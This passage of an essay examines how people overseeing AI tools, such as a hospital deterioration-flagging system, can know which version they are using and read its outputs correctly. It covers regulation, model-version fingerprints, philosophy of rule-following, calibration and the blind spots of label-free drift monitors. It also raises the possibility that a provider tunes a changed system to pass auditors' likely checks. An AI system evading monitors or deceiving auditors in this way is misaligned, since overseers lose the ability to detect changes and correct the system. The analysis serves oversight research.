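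| An engineer makes an unapproved improvement | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Someone slips a political instruction into the prompt | No | Probably not | Probably not |

A third party that substantially modifies a system becomes the legal provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. If the correction in the engineer's case counted as substantial, the hospital could have become a provider. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the hospital to tell the original vendor, who might go on assuring other people that the tool is unchanged.

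The law also needs a rule for when two copies count as the same system. Under the Digital Omnibus, if a vendor sold one unit before the high-risk rules start to apply, later units of the same type and model share its exemption as long as the design stays unchanged. Ferrario had pointed out two months earlier that the Act has no explicit criterion for when two systems are the same at a given time. This could matter for tools that learn locally. Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system. Each copy has been retrained on its own hospital's patients, so the doctor gets different diagnoses from identical data.

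### The American approach to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses predetermined change control plans. In Ferrario and Hatherley's description, the manufacturer specifies in advance the kinds of change it expects to make to the model, writes a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective, and monitors performance in real use. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, a manufacturer with an authorized plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission to the FDA.

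The EU and the US both approve a range of changes in advance, but an American plan focuses more on the procedure for each change, and the FDA reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, providers can assess many stand-alone systems themselves, although medical devices go through the assessment in EU device law. A nurse can't tell from either arrangement whether the vendor has made any of the permitted changes yet. If a plan allows monthly retraining, the vendor may have retrained the tool three times by June or not at all, and the tool is authorized in both cases.

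### Update opacity

The doctors in the stroke example use an authorized tool the whole time and can still misread it. Part of their difficulty is what Hatherley calls update opacity, the inability to explain why a new version's output differs from the old one's. These doctors want to know why the tool now recommends transfer for a patient when last month it would have recommended keeping that patient on site. Software that explains a model's outputs usually describes the current version, which isn't enough to explain the change.

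Hatherley cites experiments in which updates to an AI system disrupted users' mental models of it, and users and the AI together performed much worse until the users adjusted. The period just after an update is therefore risky even if the new version is better, and the risk lasts longer if users can't see what changed.

Worrying about AI updates may look like a double standard, since doctors also cope with colleagues who change their minds and with revised clinical guidelines. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about her change of mind, that a minor update can alter a model's behavior dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. This reply works better for colleagues than for guidelines. A doctor can't ask a guideline why it changed, but guidelines normally carry a date, and the doctor can look up what the committee revised. Much of the trouble with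 AI updates may therefore come from doctors not being told about them, and notice is easier to provide than an explanation.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for when to give notice. The vendor measures the system on every requirement in its profile at deployment, measures it again after each update, and combines the differences into a single number. It tells users about the update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

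Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the list after the update, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The combined difference Δ could be the sum of the absolute differences. In the stroke example, if Δ crossed the threshold, the doctors' screen would show a banner with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before.

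The rule is sensible, but it can only detect changes that the profile measures. If the profile records only overall accuracy, an update that gets five more elderly patients right and five more younger ones wrong shows no change, and the doctors aren't told. The rule also compares every version with the one at deployment. This keeps many small updates from adding up unnoticed, but a doctor who joined after the second update learned on a different version.

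Ferrario and Hatherley also describe what could happen without notice of the update. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows the tool's advice to monitor a patient who needs a transfer, and the patient gets worse. The vendor can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived. Neither can show that the doctor had usable knowledge of how the tool's behavior had changed.

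Knowing that a system is authorized is therefore not enough to interpret its output correctly. An overseer also needs to know which authorized version is running and what its outputs indicate, unless the approved range is so narrow that outputs indicate the same thing in every version. A wide range is acceptable if the nurse treats a flag only as a reason to send a doctor, but if she relies on the 27% figure, even a planned retraining could mislead her.

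### Whether a name still leads to the same system

For most software, finding out which version is running is routine. When a security researcher reports a flaw in version 1.4.2 of a program, other people can check whether they have that version. With an AI system that runs on a provider's servers, users see a name, and the provider decides what runs under that name.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines what a name would have to do to support claims about safety. A mechanism, such as the provider's routing of requests, links an identifier, such as a model name, to a configuration. The identifier has referential stability over a context if it leads to the same configuration throughout that context, which can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. In symbols, r(i; c) = s for every observation c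 in the context C, where i is the identifier, r is the mechanism and s is one particular configuration. A name can be stable over a week but not a year, or for customers in one country but not in two.

A claim about a system is bound if its identifier leads to a configuration and keeps referring to it throughout the context in which people want to use the claim, and unbound otherwise. For example, the claim that the hospital tool catches 90% of the patients who deteriorate combines a finding about the configuration in the trial with an assertion that tonight's flags come from that configuration. If the vendor has replaced the model under the same product name, the finding is still true of the trial, but the claim is now unbound because the name no longer leads to the tool that the hospital tested. The new tool might also catch 90%, in which case a nurse who relies on the claim is right, but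 the trial gives her much less reason to think so.

Unbound claims are hard to check. If researchers report that a model refuses a kind of request and others can't reproduce the result, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the provider may have changed the model in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis also mention reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions acted, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

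The system behind a name can change without anyone acting in bad faith. Providers replace filters, move traffic between machines and test new versions on some of their users as ordinary maintenance. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider the possibility that a provider deliberately tunes a changed system to give the old answers to questions an auditor is likely to ask.

Their definition is ambiguous about which changes matter. Stability requires the same configuration throughout, but an identifier counts as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. If every difference counts, all safety claims about the system stop applying after each security patch. Counting only material differences requires somebody to decide which ones are material, and so to choose again between the three tests of sameness. A sensible standard for an overseer would be that the identifier always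 leads to a configuration within the approved range.

### OpenAI's system fingerprints

One of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns a field called system_fingerprint with each response, which is more precise than a name. In its documentation, OpenAI described the field as identifying the configuration that served the request and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference.

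Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to fix the version. Each measurement consisted of 100 requests with the same prompt, settings, account and location, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
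|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest name, no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses, so two responses picked at random from the two months would share a fingerprint less than one time in five. A customer who raised an alarm at every new value would raise alarms constantly.

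The fingerprints still carry some information about which model is answering, although they also vary a great deal for other reasons. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version at the time. The May and November 2024 versions shared no values with any other model name.

A changed fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the model behaves differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field depends on, and a different machine or a new release of the serving software could be enough to change it. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints but did not test whether the answers differed. They treat the variation as noise that any method for recognizing a model from outside will have to tolerate. Their result shows that the field is a poor reference, but it is weak evidence of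 how much these models drifted. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

### What an outsider can confirm

Fingerprints are one provider's mechanism. Abraham and Bucknall scored their nine providers on twenty-nine questions, and the totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37. The low scores don't mean that the companies neglect safety testing. Six of the nine publish comparisons of safety between successive versions, and some of their reports are very long. What the companies mostly leave out is the connection between those reports and the system that answers a customer's request:

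| What the provider offers | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| A published list of which version each general name currently leads to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested, in a form customers can request | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the system answering is the one evaluated | 0 |

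OpenAI's report on GPT-5 is an example of the missing connection. It gives detailed safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not state which dated version produced the scores. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the scores are unbound even if they are all accurate.

Anthropic is the partial exception. It stated in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures are useful as a worst case, but they don't all describe the model customers use.

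Outsiders could try to close the gap by rerunning the published tests. But the terms of service of six of the nine providers either restrict such benchmarking outright or forbid competing uses in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest mechanism in their sample. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Attestation is meant to replace that kind of trust with proof.

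A company that builds hospital tools on one of these models is in much the same position as the nurse. It can promise the hospital that its own software has not changed, but it can usually identify the model only by the provider's label, unless its contract entitles it to better information.

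## Whether correctness requires an independent standard

The strong conclusion is that an overseer without a reference cannot read the output correctly. It depends on premise 2, that a correct reading needs a standard independent of the reader's impression. This premise comes from the private language argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein was writing about words for sensations, so even if he was right, his argument may not apply to a nurse reading flags.

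### The private diarist

Wittgenstein imagines a language that nobody but its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about. A diary in code doesn't qualify, because someone could break the code. His example is a man who writes "S" in a calendar on each day that he has a particular sensation. The man concentrates on the sensation as he writes "S" and believes that this gives the sign a meaning. He can't define it in words, because other people could then understand it.

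This works only if he remembers the connection correctly. Suppose he first writes "S" on Monday and writes it again on Thursday. Wittgenstein objects that nothing makes Thursday's entry correct or incorrect: "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so the word "right" has no use here.

A word with no incorrect uses has no meaning. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* gives the example that "table" is a word rather than a squiggle because people can use it wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* considers two things the diarist could mean by "S" on Thursday. If he means whatever he is feeling now, the entry can't be false, so it doesn't record anything. If he means the sensation he named on Monday, the sign must have had a definite use on Monday for him to keep to, and concentrating on a feeling doesn't give it one. Similarly, someone who points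 at a red cup and calls it a "blick" hasn't settled whether a red plate or a white cup is a blick.

Wittgenstein writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The diarist might try to check his memory against another memory, such as a mental table that pairs signs with sensations. Wittgenstein compares him to a traveler who isn't sure when a train leaves and pictures a page of the timetable. The picture helps only if it is accurate, and if the traveler can't test it, it can't confirm what he first remembered. Wittgenstein likens this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

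Comparing two copies of a newspaper can expose errors that vary between copies, such as a smudge that turned a 3 into an 8, but not errors that all the copies share, such as a misreported election result. Checking a gauge against itself has the same limitation, and so does running the same patient's data through the hospital tool twice. The nurse might discover that the tool's scores vary at random, but not that a silent update has shifted both scores.

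### Nothing to check, or no way to check it

Philosophers disagree about how the private language argument works. In *Five Private Language Arguments*, Law (2007) distinguishes five main interpretations of the diary passage. In *Discussions of a Private Language*, Munz (2024) reports that Peter Hacker finds several arguments in these remarks, while Barry Stroud denies that Wittgenstein was trying to prove anything of the kind. The disagreement that matters for premise 2 is whether the diarist merely lacks a way to check his entries or has nothing to check.

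For decades, most commentators thought that the diarist might misremember which sensation he called "S" and have no way to find out. On their reading, people can correct one another's mistakes about public objects but not about private sensations, and where nobody can correct a mistake, it makes no sense to talk of being correct.

The last step is verificationist, meaning it ties what makes sense to what someone could find out. It is doubtful because the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either odd or even, although nobody will ever know which. Without this step, the argument shows only that the diarist can't know whether his entries are correct.

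The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this interpretation. It holds that the problem is that nothing definite happened on Monday for the diarist to remember, not that his memory may be unreliable on Thursday. A memory can be inaccurate only if it is a memory of something. This version of the argument doesn't need verificationism and is a stronger objection to the diarist, but it applies to fewer cases, because it threatens a reading only if there is nothing apart from the reader's impression for the reading to get right.

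### Ayer's objection

A. J. Ayer objected to this argument in 1954, in a symposium with Rush Rhees on whether there can be a private language. If the traveler checks his mental picture against the printed timetable at the station, he still has to recognize the figures on the page. If he asks a clerk to read them out, he has to recognize the clerk's words. Unless he can trust some act of recognition without checking it, he can never finish checking anything. So if the lack of a further check disqualifies the diarist, it disqualifies everyone else too.

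Ayer was right that people can't certify every standard before they use it. But even uncertified, the printed timetable has an advantage over the pictured one, because it can contradict the traveler. If he remembers 9:15 and the page has 9:50, he will be surprised, whereas his mental picture comes from the same memory he is trying to check. A reference is independent if it could conflict with the person's impression, even if it isn't beyond doubt.

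Ayer also imagined a Robinson Crusoe who grows up alone on an island and invents names for the things he finds there. Asaro (1994), in *A Case for Private Language*, replies with a story in which Crusoe marks a tree to record whether its fruit is edible. Later he takes the mark to mean "edible", eats the fruit and falls ill. He either marked the tree wrongly or misread his mark, and he has only his memory to decide which. Asaro concludes that only other speakers could give Crusoe's marks a settled meaning.

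That seems too strong. Crusoe lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions, and his illness shows him that something went wrong, even if he can't tell what. A nurse who learned that few of her flagged patients had deteriorated would likewise know that her reading had been off, but she couldn't tell from this alone whether the tool had changed, the patients had changed, or she had worried too much about flags from the start.

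### Plus and quus

Even if a system does follow a definite rule, its past outputs may not reveal which one. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everyone's experience of addition has some limit, and 57 stands in for it.
2. Someone asks the person for 68 + 57. The person answers 125, confident that this is what "plus" has always required.
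3. A skeptic suggests that until now the person meant "quus" by "plus". To quus two numbers is to add them if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise to answer 5. So the answer that fits the person's past meaning is 5.
4. The person's past answers can't refute the skeptic, because plus and quus give the same result in every case so far.
5. Past intentions don't seem to help either. In a passage that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reproduces, Kripke points out that he never told himself in advance what 68 + 57 should be and gave himself "only a finite number of examples".
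6. A more general instruction, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, only moves the problem. The skeptic can ask what the person meant by "count".

As Verheggen presents the problem in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the skeptic asks what makes the person so sure of having meant plus. The skeptic isn't suggesting that the person is bad at arithmetic. Kripke goes beyond ordinary doubt and concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus and not quus.

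The fourth step applies directly to AI systems. Let f be the approved rule for turning patient data into flags, and let D be the set of cases on record. For any new case x outside D, another rule g matches f on every case in D but differs from it on x. There are usually a great many such rules. For example, a simple tool that uses only 20 yes-or-no measurements has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of them. If the record covers 10,000 of these, 1,038,576 remain, and 2 to the power of 1,038,576 different rules fit the record.

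Nearly all of those rules are absurd, but ordinary software faults can produce quus-like behavior. A program that stores patients' ages in two digits works normally until a patient turns 100, then treats that patient as a newborn. If an update introduces this fault, the nurse could read flags for months without any output differing from the approved tool's. The record can still be good evidence about new cases, but only given assumptions about which departures are likely.

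### What the committee approved

Unlike with Kripke's adder, there is usually a plain fact about what a machine will do next. The tool's weights and code determine how it will handle the case of a 100-year-old patient, apart from any built-in randomness or a hardware fault. The nurse may not know what the tool will do, but an engineer can find out by entering the case.

Kripke considered machines and was not satisfied with this reply. A machine can break down, and whether an output is correct or the result of a breakdown depends on what the machine's designers intended. The files determine what the tool does but not what it is supposed to do.

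This creates a difficulty for the hospital's safety committee. If the committee approved a particular set of files, then treating a 100-year-old as a newborn is authorized whenever those files produce that result. If the committee approved a tool that behaves as it did in the trial, then the trial results don't determine how the tool should treat patients unlike any in the trial. The committee can avoid most of the trouble by writing down what the tool is for and which patients it covers. Reading "flags adults at high risk of deterioration" as excluding people over 99 would be perverse, though a skeptic could do it.

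### Disputes over Kripke's reading

Kripke answers the skeptic by saying that a person counts as meaning "plus" if other speakers accept their answers as addition. This makes correctness depend on a community and immediately rules out a private language. Wright (1984) explains in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that Kripke treats the private language argument as a direct corollary of the preceding remarks about rules. Traditional readings had concentrated on the later passages about sensations.

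Many scholars doubt that this was Wittgenstein's view. He states the paradox that any course of action can be made to fit a rule, and in the next paragraph calls it a misunderstanding. He thinks "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", which people show in practice when they follow the rule or break it. David Pears argues in *Man as the Measure* (London Review of Books) that for Wittgenstein the paradox results from the mistaken assumption that something in the mind must fix a word's correct use in every possible case. Kripke himself was careful about this, describing his book as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

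To understand a flag, an overseer such as the nurse doesn't need to know whether Kripke or his critics are right about Wittgenstein. If Kripke is right, she has the community she needs, because she and her colleagues share a language and agree on what the manual means by "high risk". If his critics are right, her training in the practice of using flags is enough.

But the community's agreement doesn't make her estimate of the risk correct. If twenty nurses all take a flag to indicate a 27% risk and the true figure is now 13%, all twenty are wrong. Wittgenstein imagines a critic asking whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true. He answers that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say in it is true or false.

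### Whether the argument applies to the overseer

Whether the nurse reads a flag correctly depends on what happens to her patients, whereas nothing makes the diarist's entries right or wrong. If 13% of flagged patients deteriorate, a nurse who takes a flag to indicate a 13% risk has read it correctly, regardless of what she can find out or how confident she feels. Whether the tool is still the authorized one also depends on facts outside her mind.

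Wittgenstein describes a case much closer to hers. Suppose the diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer shows his blood pressure rising. From then on he can announce that his blood pressure is rising without using the instrument. It no longer matters whether he has identified the sensation correctly, only whether his blood pressure is rising. If he puts the manometer away and an illness later breaks the connection, his blood pressure will still be the standard for his announcements, but without access to it he may not notice that they are wrong.

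| Person | Is there something to be right about? | Can the person check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The diarist who writes "S" | No, on Wittgenstein's account | No |
| The man who has put his manometer away | Yes | No |
| A nurse who has only the flags | Yes | No |
| A safety officer with a quarter's patient outcomes | Yes | Yes |

Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that a standard must exist, but false if it means that the reader must have that standard, which is what the strong conclusion requires. A nurse without a reference can read a flag correctly, and the private language argument gives no reason to think otherwise. That argument also doesn't affect the weak conclusion, that she can't know her reading is correct.

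Some overseers are closer to the diarist. Suppose a company buys a tool that scores job applicants for "leadership potential". The recruiters have no other way of judging this quality, and they gradually come to use the phrase for whoever scores highly. When the vendor replaces the model, different people score highly, and the recruiters say that those people have leadership potential. It is hard to say what the recruiters have got wrong, because only the scores ever settled what they meant by the phrase. The strong conclusion is plausible here. The company could escape it by defining the phrase by a later outcome, such as how well the applicants' teams perform. Until then, even a perfect record of the model's configuration would only show whether the scores came from the approved model. It wouldn't make the recruiters' readings correct.

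### Thermometers before there was a trusted thermometer

If the nurse's standard is what happens to patients, somebody has to find out what happened, using records and tests that could also be wrong. The records and tests then need checking against something else, which also needs checking. This is another form of Ayer's point, and it can seem to show that no reference would ever be good enough.

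*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists dealt with a similar problem in measuring temperature. To infer a temperature from the height of a column of mercury, someone has to know how the height varies with temperature. Finding that out by experiment means comparing heights with known temperatures, which requires a thermometer that already works.

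People first judged temperature by touch, which is crude but useful. They then built thermoscopes, sealed tubes of fluid without a numerical scale, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. The thermoscopes mostly agreed with touch, which was a reason to trust them, and people then used them to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the fluid in a thermoscope placed in it settles at one level.

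A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, but the boiling point of water varied more than people had hoped. Even at the same air pressure, water may boil at a somewhat higher temperature in a glass vessel than in a metal one. The temperature of the steam above it was steadier, and experimenters could establish this without knowing any temperatures. If an instrument returned to the same mark whenever it was in steam, that was good evidence that the steam's temperature was constant, because otherwise variations in the steam and the instrument would always have to cancel each other out.

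Thermometers that agree at fixed points such as freezing and boiling can disagree at other temperatures, because different fluids expand differently. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested each type of thermometer against others of its own type. He assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so thermometers that give different readings for it can't all be right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

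Regnault had ruled out a rival to air thermometers without a true thermometer to compare it with. He hadn't proved that air thermometers were right, since they could all have shared an error. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use that to correct the first.

### What calibration against a standard achieves

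Once a good thermometer exists, a laboratory can calibrate others against it. Technicians put both instruments in the same bath, record what the new one shows at each temperature on the standard, and use the results to convert its later indications into temperatures, with a stated uncertainty. Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, argues in *Calibration* (2017) that the comparison also requires a model of how both instruments behave and of what else could affect them, such as uneven heating in the bath. If the two instruments disagree, the technicians use the model to work out how much of the difference comes from the new one.

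The conversion therefore applies only while the instrument and its surroundings stay close enough to the model's assumptions, which is why laboratories recalibrate their instruments periodically. The hospital's trial calibrated the tool, as the bath calibrates a thermometer, so the nurse could convert a flag into a risk.

Standards have errors as well. The international definition of the second refers to a caesium atom under ideal conditions that no real clock achieves. Tal's *Making Time* (2016) describes how the world keeps time anyway. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures calculates Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time, from hundreds of atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have kept steadier time. It then tells each laboratory how far its own clock was off. A few especially accurate caesium clocks help keep the average close to the definition, but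 they also have errors, which their operators estimate.

### Agreement without a final standard

Trust in a reference can come from its agreement with other references, even if each is open to doubt, provided that they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is the case with thermometers and clocks. The regress objection assumes instead that trust has to pass down from a reference that is beyond doubt. Wittgenstein makes the related point that what people call measuring depends partly on "a certain constancy in results of measurement". If rulers gave a different length every time, there would be no practice of measuring length, and so no correct way to measure it.

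The value of agreement depends on how independent the references are. Suppose a hospital uses two sources to decide whether each patient deteriorated, such as a doctor's review of the chart and the intensive care unit's admission log. Each source is wrong about 10% of patients, whether or not they deteriorated. If ρ is the correlation between the two sources' errors, both are wrong about the same patient with probability

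0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation between errors | How often the sources agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 (same errors) | 100% | 10% |

When two sources with independent errors agree, they are far more reliable than either is alone, even though no third source has certified either. Sources that make the same errors always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence, as with copies of the same newspaper. Frequent agreement can therefore be a bad sign if the sources share an origin.

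Someone still has to judge how independent the sources are, and that judgment can be wrong. But it rests on ordinary knowledge, such as who wrote each record and what they had seen, and people can test it by adding a different kind of source. The process always leaves some chance of error, but it only has to be reliable enough for the decision at hand. A ward deciding when to call a doctor needs much less precision than a laboratory comparing atomic clocks.

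The comparison with thermometers has a limit. Regnault could repeat his measurements because glass and air behaved the same way from week to week, but a vendor can change an AI tool between comparisons. The tool can also influence the records that the hospital checks it against. If a doctor reviewing a chart can see that the tool flagged the patient, they may be more likely to conclude that the patient deteriorated. If flagged patients go to intensive care as a precaution, the admission log will also match the flags more closely. The chart review and the log would then agree with each other and with the tool partly because the tool influenced both.

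## What the output alone can reveal

The weak conclusion is that an overseer without an independent reference cannot know her reading is correct. It depends on premise 3, that a system can drift while its output stays plausible. The hospital example satisfies this premise by design, since the tool raises 67 flags per 1,000 patients both before and after the silent change. But an invented example can only show that such drift is possible. An overseer also needs to know which kinds of drift stay hidden and what it takes to find the rest.

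### Outputs that favor neither possibility

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which an output should change the nurse's mind. Let D mean that the tool has drifted, A that it is still as approved, and o the output she sees. Then

P(D | o) = P(o | D) × P(D) / P(o)

P(A | o) = P(o | A) × P(A) / P(o)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(o):

P(D | o) / P(A | o) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(o | D) / P(o | A)]

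The odds that the tool has drifted, given its output, equal the odds before seeing the output multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the output from a drifted tool divided by its probability from the approved one. If the output is equally likely from both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor has made the silent change, which is odds of 1 to 9. The probability that a given patient gets a flag is 0.067 whether or not the vendor has made the change, and the probability of no flag is 0.933. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds are still 1 to 9 after 1,000 patients. The flags give her no reason for worry or reassurance, but the lack of reassurance is easier to overlook because a month of ordinary flags may feel like evidence that the tool is fine.

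Ordinary flags are evidence against obvious changes. Suppose half of her 10% is for changes she would certainly notice, such as a fault that stops the tool flagging anyone. A month of ordinary flags rules those out, so the chance that the tool has already drifted falls to 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. More ordinary months won't lower it further.

Under Premise 3, the output stays plausible, but it need not be equally likely with or without drift. Suppose an update raises the flag rate from 67 to 80 per 1,000. Each flag still looks normal, but it multiplies the odds of drift by 80/67, or 1.19, and each unflagged patient multiplies them by 0.986. On average, it would take about 2,300 patients to raise the odds 20-fold. So a plausible output can carry evidence of drift that is too weak to notice on its own, and a statistical comparison with a baseline sample could combine this evidence across many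 outputs.

### Monitors that use no outcomes

Organizations often monitor their AI systems with software that compares recent data with older data. Many of these monitors don't use outcomes, because outcomes can be slow or expensive to obtain.

What such a monitor can find depends on what has changed. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, and separate three cases:

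- **Virtual drift.** The inputs change, but the outcome depends on them as before. The ward admits older patients, for example, but patients with the same measurements are as likely to deteriorate as they used to be.
- **Real drift.** The inputs keep their distribution, but P(Y | X) changes. A new infection might make the same vital signs more dangerous.
- **Mixture drift.** Both change.

Without outcomes, a monitor of inputs can detect only virtual drift and mixture drift. It computes some quantity T(X), and if the distribution of X hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of T(X), so neither a different formula nor more data would help.

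The outputs of an unchanged model add no information beyond its inputs. Apart from any built-in randomness, such a model is a fixed function f of its inputs X, so anything computed from X and f(X) is still a function of X. The same applies to the model's stated confidence and to disagreements between two unchanged models. In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to imitate the first and treated a rise in imitation errors as a sign of drift. The method worked on benchmark data, but they acknowledge that without outcomes it can detect only changes in the inputs.

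Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a number on the limit. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A monitor that has to tell the old condition from the new one can be right, averaged over the two conditions, at most

½ × (1 + d)

of the time. If d is 0 this is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and if d is 0.1 it is 55%. The distance is between joint distributions, which matters in practice. A ward could have as many patients with a fast pulse as before, and as many with low blood pressure, but more with both. A monitor that examines each measurement separately would miss this, although a better monitor could find it.

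Sanderink tested the theorem on image classification, with a monitor that averaged a model's predictions of its own errors over 10,000 images. When the images were corrupted, the monitor's score for telling good conditions from bad was 0.955, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, the score was exactly 0.5.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

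A change in the inputs is visible, but what it implies for accuracy depends on its cause. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without outcomes, unless some assumption settles how outcomes now depend on inputs.

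Suppose the hospital tool starts flagging 110 patients per 1,000 instead of 67. This could have happened in several ways:

| Why there are more flags | Flagged patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|
| More patients have worrying measurements, which are as dangerous as before | 27% |
| More patients are deteriorating, and the tool still catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 58% |
| The vendor lowered the threshold, and all the extra flags go to patients who stay well | 16% |

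The nurse sees 110 flags in each case, but she should take a flag more than three times as seriously in one case as in another.

Estimates made without outcomes can still be good when their assumption holds. Garg and colleagues propose a method based on how often a model's confidence exceeds a threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods in this field commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed. The assumption is sometimes reasonable, but an overseer can't rely on it when trying to find out whether P(Y | X) has changed.

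### Silent updates and monitors of scores

Sanderink's limit applies to an unchanged model in a changing world, but in the nurse's case the vendor has changed the model. If an update garbles a laboratory input, the tool no longer turns patients' records into flags in the same way. Software with access to both the records and the flags could find that patients with abnormal laboratory results now get fewer flags than before, even without data on their outcomes. Changes to a model are therefore easier to detect, in principle, than changes in what the measurements mean for patients. Detecting them requires the inputs and a record of how the approved tool treated similar ones, and a nurse who has only the flags has neither.

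Many monitors also condense each case into a single score, so they can miss changes that leave the scores looking the same. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, studied a type of monitor that in effect bets against the data being unchanged and raises an alarm as its winnings grow. The score was a digit classifier's confidence in its best guess. An ordinary stream of handwritten letters set off the monitor quickly. But when Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit with a letter that the classifier was about equally confident about, chosen at random from the five closest matches, the monitor didn't react.

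Some hidden changes do no harm to an overseer who only needs accurate forecasts. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a large shift that a monitor of this type misses even though it uses outcomes. The inputs and outcomes both moved far from their old values, but the relation between them stayed the same, so the forecasts were as good as before. A hidden change is dangerous when the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcomes has changed.

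### A test on 1.37 million loans

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested monitoring without outcomes on 1.37 million loans that Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Lenders have strong reason to want such monitoring because they may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then ran four monitors on the loans from each of the next ten years. The monitors tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of borrower characteristics such as income, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the distribution of the model's confidence. To simulate real drift, Solozobov flipped the outcomes of some loans, so that a repaid loan counted as a default and a default as repaid, but left the borrower data unchanged. The share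 of flipped outcomes rose from 3% in 2009 to 25% in 2013 and stayed there.

Flipping the outcomes had no effect on any monitor in any year. Solozobov also added noise to the borrowers' characteristics, with and without flipping the outcomes, and the monitors' readings were again identical in both cases.

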